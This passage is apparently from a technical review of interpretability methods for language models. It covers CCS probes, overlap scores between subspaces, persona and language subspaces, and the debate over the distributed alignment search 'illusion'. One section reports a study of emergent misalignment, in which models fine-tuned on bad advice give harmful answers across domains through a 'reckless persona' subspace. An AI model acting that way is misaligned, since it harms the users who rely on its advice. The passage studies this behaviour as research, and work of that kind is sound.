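where $x^+$ ends in "Yes" and $x^-$ in "No". The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of the probabilities is near 0, which keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

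Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy these conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe could assign probability 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it.

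Farquhar and colleagues showed experimentally that this happens. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other label-free methods, PCA and k-means clustering, then classified the reviews by sentiment no better than chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS runs separated the reviews by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than their accuracies alone would predict, although PCA does not use logical consistency. The researchers concluded that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

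More recent work supports the same conclusion. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, added to mathematics problems a character who agrees with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods then lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points and a change of tense by less than two, which fits the idea that more prominent features have a larger effect. Nearly all methods sorted politicians' statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) offers a partial diagnostic by recasting CCS as an eigenvalue problem, in which the eigenvalues indicate how well a dataset isolates a single feature.

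Paired instructions reduce the danger because Jang and colleagues remove the prominent feature from a probe that already has a target, whereas CCS turns that feature into the probe. If Alice's opinion dominated their paired differences, the correction would remove an irrelevant dimension or part of the judgment, but it would not produce a detector of Alice's opinion. The pairs also hold the input fixed, so any feature that contributes equally under both instructions cancels. Features that interact with the instruction may not cancel. "Banana" and "Shed" also appeared in both texts of each CCS pair, and the methods could find them only because the words interacted with the answer that followed.

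Prominence still matters when choosing pairs, because SVD ranks directions by how much the differences within pairs vary along them. The format pairs supplied about six stable directions and repaired only about half of the damage under negation. Researchers have to know or guess that response meaning is the problem before they can choose pairs that reveal it.

Correcting the probe with these pairs also doesn't remove shortcuts in the content. Suppose correct answers contain more familiar phrases, and familiarity is a third coordinate in the negation example. Familiarity is the same under both questions, so the paired differences are zero in that coordinate and the correction leaves it in the probe. A target-fitted probe would also rely on familiarity, so the close match between the last two columns of the table could not reveal the shortcut.

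## Estimating the same persona or language subspace twice

Another way to check a subspace is to estimate it a second time, from different data or by a different method, and measure how closely the two estimates agree. Jang and colleagues used agreement between estimates from two halves of their data to decide how many directions to keep. Other researchers have used agreement to argue that a persona or a language has its own subspace. The strength of that argument depends on how closely two subspaces agree when they have nothing relevant in common.

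### Principal angles and overlap

Two directions agree if the angle between them is small. Subspaces with several dimensions are harder to compare because the same plane has infinitely many bases, so matching basis vectors one by one can give identical planes a low score. Principal angles don't depend on the choice of basis. If the columns of $U$ form an orthonormal basis for one subspace and the columns of $V$ form one for the other, the singular values of $U^\top V$ are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on.

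For two subspaces with $k$ dimensions each, the mean squared cosine gives a single overlap score:

$$\mathrm{overlap}(U, V) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose that $U$ has the columns $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and $V$ has the columns $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The singular values are 1 and 0.6, so the angles are 0 and 53 degrees and the overlap is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. As *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out, this is also the average share of squared length that the columns of $V$ lose when someone removes $U$.

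### Why beating chance is easy

The chance level is $k/d$, by symmetry. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each has an expected value of $1/d$. In a basis that includes the columns of $U$, the part of the vector inside the subspace consists of $k$ of these coordinates, so its expected squared length is $k/d$. Averaging over the columns of a random $V$ gives the same value. For four-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, chance is 4/5,120, or about 0.0008.

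The overlap expected by chance rises with the size of the subspaces, so a raw overlap can mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares subspaces from separate training runs of sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features. The overlap was 0.761 in Pythia-70M and 0.274 in the larger Pythia-6.9B. But the Pythia-70M subspaces filled so much of the available space that the overlap expected by chance was 0.686, compared with 0.029 for Pythia-6.9B.

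Two small subspaces can overlap far more than chance even when they are unrelated, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. If two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces both contain one dominant direction and are otherwise random, their overlap is about 0.25, which is 320 times chance. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment and political leaning had an overlap of about 0.19, whereas chance in a model with 4,096 dimensions would be 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) reports an overlap of nearly 1.0 between subspaces for correct and wrong answers. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) defends its behaviour subspaces by their stability under resampling and their distance from a random baseline, but these are weak tests because a subspace made up only of dominant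 directions would pass both.

Drawing the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations makes the baseline stricter. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) warns that this can fail in Llama and Qwen models, where a few coordinates take enormous values. Nearly all the random directions then align with those coordinates, and the baseline is close to 1 for any subspace that includes part of them. The paper recommends standardising every coordinate first.

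### One persona in four domains

Language models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning draws on a representation of a reckless speaker that the model already has. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write a neutral response to each of 12 questions in medicine, finance, sports and code, then ran each response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The response tokens were identical, so the difference in activations came from the prompt alone.

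For each domain, Nadaf stacked the differences from 24 layers and took the four leading directions. He built subspaces for writing style and topic the same way, using contrasts such as formal versus casual.

| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Typical angle between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 0.801 | 25° |
| Persona | 0.513 | 45° |
| Topic | 0.455 | 50° |

The persona overlap is 657 times chance and varied little among the six pairs of domains (0.479 to 0.545), but the style overlap was much higher. Formal and casual wording differ in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code, so a superficial contrast can produce very similar subspaces across domains. In an earlier version, Nadaf reused one formal–casual pair in every domain, which inflated the style score further. The table uses 12 varied style pairs, and style still scored highest. High overlap between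 domains therefore cannot show that the persona subspace captures more than style.

Nadaf instead uses a containment test, which measures how much of the persona subspace lies inside the style subspace. For each contrast, he combined the four domain subspaces into an eight-dimensional core. On average, 18.2% of the persona core lay inside the style core and 9.7% inside the topic core. Before seeing the results, he had required containment below 30% and a persona overlap between domains at least twice as large as the overlap with style. The ratio was 2.8, though it compares an overlap between four-dimensional subspaces with one between eight-dimensional cores.

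The two cores overlap unevenly. An average overlap of 0.182 across eight dimensions means that the squared cosines add up to 1.46, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two are appreciable. The largest squared cosine must therefore be roughly 0.7 or more, so at least one persona direction lies mostly inside the style core. The leading persona direction carries between 43 and 50% of the squared length of the persona differences in each domain. If this is the direction shared with style, style accounts for much more of the persona contrast than 18%.

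Nadaf presents the result as a distinction between two measured objects, since the boundary between persona and style might be different with other prompts. A closer control would use prompts describing speakers who differ in a harmless trait, such as shyness. If the subspace estimated from those prompts contained most of the persona core, the core would represent descriptions of a speaker in general, and "reckless persona" would be too narrow a name for it.

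Interventions give better evidence that the subspace matters. Nadaf estimated a version of it separately at three layers and removed it throughout a fine-tuning run on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 27.5%. However, the random subspace did not carry the same share of the activations as the persona subspace. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on, and adherence fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf says he cannot tell whether he removed a structure for misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

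### Controls with shuffled labels and another concept

The overlap score gives every dimension equal weight, although the last direction in a subspace may carry almost nothing. Suppose two estimates agree perfectly on a direction that carries 90% of the variation and are perpendicular on another that carries 10%. Their overlap is 0.5, even though they agree on nearly everything that matters. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, use a weighted score instead:

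$$\mathrm{capture} = \frac{\lVert M V\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}$$

Each row of $M$ is the centred average activation for one value of a concept, computed on one part of the data, and $V$ is the subspace estimated on the other part. In the example, the capture is 0.9.

Du and colleagues asked how sentiment changes with tone and audience. They had GPT-4o describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. For each pair, they subtracted the bad outcome's activation from the good outcome's, then removed the direction that all these differences share. They estimated a three-dimensional subspace for tone and another for audience from what remained, once on 155 training events and once on 33 test events. They kept all versions of an event in the same split, so the two estimates could not agree merely because they shared events.

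They compared the capture with two baselines. For the first, they shuffled the tone labels among the versions of each event 500 times and repeated the whole estimation. The shuffled data keep the same texts and dominant directions, so any agreement due to those also appears in the baseline. Captures with the true labels exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled captures by 0.46 to 0.65 in all six combinations of three models and two concepts. The second baseline used the audience subspace to capture tone and the tone subspace to capture audience. The matching subspace's advantage over the other one exceeded its shuffled counterpart by 0.36 to 0.59. This comparison excludes structure shared by tone and audience, which neither a random subspace nor shuffled labels would reveal.

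Du and colleagues also erased the subspaces. Removing the true subspace reduced their measures of tone and audience to 46 to 64% of their original value. Removing a subspace from shuffled labels left 97 to 99%, and removing a random three-dimensional subspace left 100%.

GPT-4o wrote both the training and test texts, so a habit such as using shorter sentences for children would appear in both estimates. Du and colleagues partly addressed this with 40 sentences by a human writer. A direction for formal and casual tone, fitted on the GPT-4o texts, correctly ordered 18 of 20 matched pairs, compared with about ten for random directions.

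Their results for sentiment itself show that an estimate can agree closely across events and still describe only a small part of a typical example. The shared sentiment direction from the training events had a median cosine of 0.95 to 0.98 with the average difference on test events, but it accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

### A stable subspace without a stable reading

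A subspace can also keep its share of the activations while readings from it become less accurate. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models 30 written personas and recorded activations over 15-turn conversations. They trained a linear classifier to recognise the persona from all turns together and took the ten leading directions of its weights as the persona subspace. They then kept this subspace fixed and measured its energy at each turn, which is the share of the activations' squared length that lies inside it. They also measured how well the subspace separates the personas at each turn, by checking whether an activation's nearest neighbours in it have the same persona.

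| Model | Change in energy share over the conversation | AUROC at turn 1 | AUROC at turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0071 | 0.942 | 0.871 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0017 | 0.734 | 0.675 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.643 | 0.643 |

Sun and colleagues decided in advance to call the energy stable if it varied by less than 0.05 and the separation stable if the AUROC varied by no more than 0.03. All three models passed on energy, but Llama and Mistral failed on separation.

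The energy along a direction can stay the same while the AUROC falls. Suppose that two personas have average scores of 1 and −1 along a direction, with a variance of 1 within each persona. The energy, or mean squared score, is 1 + 1 = 2. If the averages later move to 0.5 and −0.5 and the variance within each persona grows to 1.75, the energy is 0.25 + 1.75, which is still 2. With normally distributed scores, however, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.70. Energy increases with both the distance between personas and the spread within each, but a monitor's ability to tell the personas apart depends only on the ratio of the two.

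The energy test was also too lenient for Llama. Sun and colleagues report that the subspace's share of the squared length fell by 0.0071, a relative decline of about 18%, so the share was only about 4% initially. It could have dropped to zero and still stayed within the 0.05 threshold.

They conclude that the separation declines within a subspace that does not drift. But energy in a fixed subspace cannot establish this, because the directions that distinguish the personas may rotate during the conversation while other variation keeps the energy in the old subspace high. To test for drift, one could fit a separate persona subspace on late turns and measure its principal angles with the one from early turns. A probe fitted on the late turns would show whether the personas are still as easy to tell apart.

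Sun and colleagues did include a good control for the subspace as a whole, comparing it with the ten leading principal components. On all turns together, the subspace separated the personas with AUROCs of 0.909 for Llama, 0.661 for Qwen and 0.709 for Mistral. The principal components scored 0.749, 0.519 and 0.537, below the full activations for every model. The persona subspace is therefore more than the directions of greatest variance.

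### Two estimators of language

Estimating a subspace with two methods that make different assumptions can expose an artefact of one of them. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) did this for language in *Beyond Accuracy*, giving four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. Their first estimator, MEAN-SVD, treats a language as a constant offset. It averages the activations for each language and finds the directions that distinguish these averages. The second, DIFFPCA, targets changes that recur whenever a problem is translated. It subtracts from each activation the average over all translations of that problem, then finds the directions in which the remainder varies most.

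They scored each subspace by the share of the squared difference between two translations that it captures, using a benchmark that was not used to fit either estimator. At the middle layer where MEAN-SVD captured the least, its ten dimensions captured 24 to 45% of the difference, depending on the model, and ten dimensions of DIFFPCA captured 30 to 46%. Across layers, the two scores had correlations of at least 0.988.

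This agreement is weaker than it appears, because two subspaces can capture equal shares without having any direction in common. If translation moves activations equally along four perpendicular directions, a subspace containing two of them and a subspace containing the other two will each capture half. Principal angles between the two estimates would directly test whether the subspaces overlap. The estimators also used the same translations, so both would pick up side effects of translation, such as a different number of tokens.

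The controls weaken the case for calling these "language subspaces". A random ten-dimensional subspace captured 0.28% in Qwen2.5-7B, which is the chance level of 10/3,584. But ten principal components, found without language labels, captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1, slightly more than MEAN-SVD's 24.0% and 32.8%. DIFFPCA captured more than the principal components in all four models. Much of what the language subspaces capture therefore lies along the dominant directions of the activations.

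Punglia and colleagues then removed each subspace and tested a language probe they had fitted on the original activations. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent. Guessing gives about 9%.

| Subspace removed (10 dimensions) | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | R1-Distill | GLM-Z1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN-SVD | 35.7 | 24.3 | 94.6 | 33.7 |
| DIFFPCA | 44.1 | 29.6 | 92.5 | 49.4 |
| Principal components | 36.4 | 18.6 | 99.2 | 29.1 |
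| Random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Either language estimate looks specific compared with the random subspace, but not compared with the principal components, whose removal damages the probe about as much in most cases. A new probe fitted after the removal was at least 99.7% accurate in every setting, even with 100 dimensions of DIFFPCA removed, so neither estimate contains all the information about language, or even most of what a probe needs.

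### Accuracy gains and the language of the answer

Earlier work reported that models solve more math problems when researchers weaken the language subspace in the middle layers and strengthen it near the output. The proposed explanation is that language-specific variation interferes with reasoning. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. They recorded how often the answer was correct, how often it was in the language of the problem, and how often it was both.

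| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| MEAN-SVD, ten dimensions, half strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| MEAN-SVD, one dimension | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

The version in the second row had the highest accuracy, but it made the model answer in the wrong language about a fifth of the time. It lost almost nine points when only correct answers in the right language counted. The one-dimensional version gained 1.60 points. Punglia and colleagues chose it from the 37 using the same problems they scored it on, so they ask for confirmation on new problems.

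Changing only the prompt, without altering the activations, had a similar effect. When the worked examples and answer cue were in English and the problem stayed in its own language, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose by 1.78 points. With Chinese examples, it rose by 3.42 points. The share of answers in the right language fell by 65 and 95 points, respectively. The two experiments used different length limits and sets of languages, so their effect sizes are only roughly comparable, but they show that a model can gain this much accuracy just by switching to another language.

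Part of the gain may come from the length limit. The intervention experiments limited each response to 512 tokens, and without intervention 79% of the Telugu responses and 37% of the Bengali ones reached that limit. The same solution usually takes fewer tokens in English, so a model that switches to English could finish more of its answers without reasoning any better.

The gain in accuracy therefore gives little support to the label "language". The change in answer language is better evidence, because it shows that the edit affects something that controls the output language. But this effect may not be specific to the estimated language directions, since all 37 versions used one of the two language estimators. Applying the same edit to the principal components would show whether disturbing any dominant directions has the same effect.

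## When swapping a subspace changes the output for the wrong reason

Nadaf, like Punglia and colleagues, tested subspaces by removing or weakening them. An interchange intervention instead replaces a subspace's contents with those from another input, which allows a more specific prediction. If a subspace holds the month in a question about dates, swapping in another month should change the answer to match. But a swap can produce the predicted output through a pathway that has no effect when the model runs normally, even though researchers usually take a successful swap as evidence that the model uses the subspace.

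### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a source and a base:

1. Run the model on the source and store its activation $h_s$ at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the base up to the same point, where its activation is $h_b$, and replace the part of $h_b$ inside the subspace with the corresponding part of $h_s$.
3. Run the remaining layers on the result and record the output.

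With $R$ again standing for the matrix whose columns span the subspace, the patched activation is

$$\tilde h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

Everything perpendicular to the subspace keeps its value from the base. If the subspace is the whole activation space, $\tilde h$ is simply $h_s$.

Researchers predict the output by writing down a simple algorithm that the model might follow and working out what it would return if one of its variables changed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama-3.1-8B for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The algorithm's variables are the starting month and the number of months to add. Suppose the source asks for six months after October and the base asks for two months after April. Swapping the source's starting month into the base should make the model answer December, two months after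 October. The source's answer is April and the base's is June, so the model can't produce December by copying a finished answer from either prompt.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the matrix $R$ by performing many interchange interventions and using gradient descent to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's patched output and the algorithm's prediction. The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher chooses the number of dimensions. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out interventions that produce the predicted output. It measures how well swapping the subspace controls the output, not how well the subspace predicts behaviour on other data.

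At the final token of the prompt, Feucht and colleagues found subspaces for the starting month that had an IIA of nearly 100% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the IIA fell by about 80 percentage points, while subspaces for the answer began to work. They concluded that this MLP combines the two inputs.

They also tried swaps they had not trained for. When they patched from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January. Swaps from addition into questions about months, weekdays and hours gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. This is stronger evidence than IIA on the training task, because DAS had fitted each task's subspace separately.

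### How an unused direction can change the output

DAS searches for a direction that changes the output as intended, without checking whether the model normally uses it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how DAS can find one that the model does not use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output depends only on the second. The source has the activation (2, 0) and the base has (−2, 0). The first coordinate tracks the concept but affects nothing. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 for every normal input. Along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the source has a coordinate of $\sqrt{2}$ and the base has $-\sqrt{2}$, so the patch gives

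$$\tilde h = (-2, 0) + 2\sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 2)$$

Both original inputs give an output of 0, but swapping along the combined direction raises it to 2. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (2, 0) and an output of 0. Swapping only the second leaves the base unchanged, because both inputs have the same value there. Swapping along the combined direction changes the output because it turns a difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second.

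Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant. They argue that the hidden layer of an MLP will often contain both kinds. In GPT-2 Small, an output matrix maps this layer's 3,072 dimensions to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changing the activation within it has no effect on the MLP's output. If the concept is readable from the residual stream, some direction in the null space will probably track it too. A dormant direction is also easy to find, since the matrix can produce almost any vector in the residual stream, including one that later layers respond to.

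This undermines the main reason for intervening. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, and a swap is meant to rule that out. In the example, the value along the direction comes entirely from a coordinate the model doesn't use, yet swapping it still changes the output.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence that names two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears only once. If Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the right name is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other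 name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction in the hidden layer of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, aiming to make the model choose the repeated name. Without a patch, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong one's by about 3.5 on average. The table shows the percentage of this gap that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the wrong name had the higher logit on average, and a negative value means the gap grew.

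| What the patch replaced | Gap removed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping only the MLP direction removed nearly half the gap, although swapping the whole MLP activation slightly widened it. When Makelov and colleagues removed the direction's null-space part, which has no effect by itself, about 70% of the direction's effect disappeared. The direction's two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split at which a purely disconnected part and a purely dormant part would have the largest combined effect.

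Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The direction therefore captured something general about name order. But Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such an effect is poor evidence of what the MLP learned in training.

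For factual recall, they used the larger GPT-2 XL and fitted a direction to one pair of facts at a time. For example, they patched from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" to make the model answer "Rome". Patching along the fitted directions had a strong effect, which disappeared when the directions' null-space parts were removed. Replacing the whole MLP activation had almost no effect on the gap between the two answers.

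They then connected these patches to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, intervening on a single direction closely approximated ROME's edits. They scored each intervention on a scale where 0 means the new answer's probability did not change and 1 means it reached 1. Without the null-space part, every score was below 0.001. This could explain the earlier finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that ROME can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it.

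### What supports the residual-stream direction

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed its null-space part. Every direction in the residual stream is visible to some later component, so they defined the null space as the directions that the three main name-copying heads don't use to compute where to attend. The directions these heads do use form a subspace with 192 of the 768 dimensions. The residual-stream direction had 91% of its length in this subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction.

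This choice relied on the earlier account of the circuit, as did Makelov and colleagues' second check. Without using the model's final output, they computed the direction in the residual stream that most shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction from DAS, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Both directions also clearly separated the two name orders in unpatched activations, so neither depends on a dormant part. They also confirmed that the attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the DAS direction.

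The location of the patch also matters. A signal from an earlier component can bypass a patched MLP by staying in the residual stream, but it can't bypass a residual-stream patch at the same token position, because every update to that token's representation passes through the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend fitting DAS subspaces in the residual stream and checking them by more than their effect on the output.

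### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, dispute this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that the null-space test can reject a good direction. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper that turns a number $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals $x$. The network carries $x$ to the output through the third coordinate, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ should pass the test. Its part outside the null space is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues patched from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ with this shorter vector, the output rose only to 1.8, whereas the full direction gives 5.

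That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues, who note that Makelov and colleagues do this, expect it to make the loss worse. With rescaling, a patch along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, which gives an output of 5. The rescaled test still can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, because the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same rescaled remainder and passes too. With a single output number, only one direction lies outside the null space. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the test can be informative there.

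Another objection is that the MLP direction barely worked. Its IIA was only 4.2%, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a patch can remove a large share of the gap while hardly changing behaviour. For example, lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the gap, but the model still gives the same answer.

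The actual effect was much larger than in that example. A gap of 3.5 logits means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and removing 46.7% of the gap lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large shift for one component, because several components often contribute to the same decision and three shifts of this size would reverse it.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. That experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction may therefore only make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it would probably fail on other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and templates for testing.

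Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Normal activations vary both inside and outside the null space of later weights, so a direction that the model uses will usually have a component in that null space. They think a patch that works through this component shows how the network arranges its representations.

### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides hardly disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sides conclude that the MLP carries little information about name order, Wu and colleagues from the low IIA, and Makelov and colleagues from the null-space test and the whole-activation patch. They would reach different conclusions about an unused direction with a high IIA, because only Makelov and colleagues' approach includes a check that could show the direction is unused.

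They disagree about whether a route counts as part of the model's mechanism if the weights allow it but normal inputs do not use it. Makelov and colleagues concede that their results could also arise if the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name order and normally cancel each other, and the patch separated them. They think this unlikely, because the effect persists when the MLP weights are random and because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in many layers.

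They also accept that "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden layer of the toy network can make the illusory direction look like the natural one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, so their case relies on treating these components as separate units. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

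To check a subspace, we only need to know whether the model uses it on normal inputs. The whole-activation patch is the best evidence about this because it inserts an MLP activation that the model itself computed. That patch did not push the model towards the wrong name, so the effect of the fitted direction must depend on combining parts of two activations in a way that the model does not.

### Why an intervention is itself a distribution shift

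Training shapes a model's later layers to work on the activations that its earlier layers produce. A subspace patch combines part of the source input's activation with the rest of the base input's, and the result may never occur on any input. The later layers can therefore receive activations unlike those they were trained on, even when both inputs are ordinary text.

The shift can be large even if every coordinate stays in its normal range. Suppose two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. The activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are typical, each about one standard deviation from the mean along the line where the coordinates are equal. Replacing the first coordinate of (−1, −1) with that of (1, 1) gives (1, −1). The standard deviation along the line where the coordinates are opposite is only 0.1, so the patched activation is about 14 standard deviations from the mean.

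*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many intervention methods often push activations off their natural distribution. The paper considers this shift harmless if later layers do not respond to the direction in which the activation has moved, in which case the result of the intervention still stands. The shift is pernicious if it activates a hidden circuit that then produces the expected behaviour.

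Makelov and colleagues' MLP patch has the second kind of effect. Before the patch, the MLP's output varied only weakly with name order along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to, but afterward it varied strongly and with the opposite sign. The validity of an intervention therefore depends on whether later layers receive a signal that they would not normally get from that component, and we can't determine this from distance to the natural distribution alone.

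### Complement, random and cross-task controls

Patching everything outside the subspace can help expose a dormant pathway. In the two-coordinate example, the complement of $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patching along it gives (0, −2). The output is −2, which exactly cancels the effect of the first patch, as it must if replacing the whole activation has no effect. For GPT-2's MLP, if the effects are roughly additive, patching the complement should widen the gap by about 55%. Strong, opposite effects from patching the subspace and its complement are therefore a warning sign, though two real subspaces that cancel would also produce them.

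Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used this control on Llama-3-8B with prompts that each gave 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals. They found the subspace from the covariance between layer 30 activations and the target outputs. They did not train it to change the model's behaviour, which is the optimisation that can lead DAS to a dormant pathway. They then patched activations from clean prompts into corrupted versions whose examples no longer followed a consistent relation.

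| Patch from clean to corrupted prompt | Accuracy | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation (4,096 dimensions) | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| Learned subspace (73 dimensions) | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement (4,023 dimensions) | 40.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on clean prompts was 66.0%. Patching the complement restored no accuracy, even though it has 55 times as many dimensions as the subspace, so the size of the patch can't explain the result. Patching the subspace also shifts the model's output in the same direction as patching the whole activation, unlike in GPT-2's MLP.

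In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues patched in activations from prompts for another relation and counted how often the model answered according to that relation. It did so in 58.8% of cases when they patched the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with a subspace fitted to an unrelated task, and 2.5% without any patch. The random subspace is again a weak control. The cross-task subspace is a better control because it also comes from structured variation in the model's activations. It would be better still if it carried as much of the difference between the two prompts as the learned subspace did.

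None of these controls confirms Tang and colleagues' proposal that the subspace represents the relation. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where the activation may already contain the answer. The clean and corrupted prompts contained the same question, so a subspace that carried only the answer "Paris" would restore accuracy just as well as one that carried "capital of". The swaps between relations have the same problem if both prompts are about the same entity. A better test would take the source activation from a prompt about another country's capital. The model should then name the capital of the country in its own prompt if the subspace carries the relation, or the other capital if it carries the answer. Feucht and colleagues' months experiment avoids this problem because the predicted answer is not the answer to either prompt.

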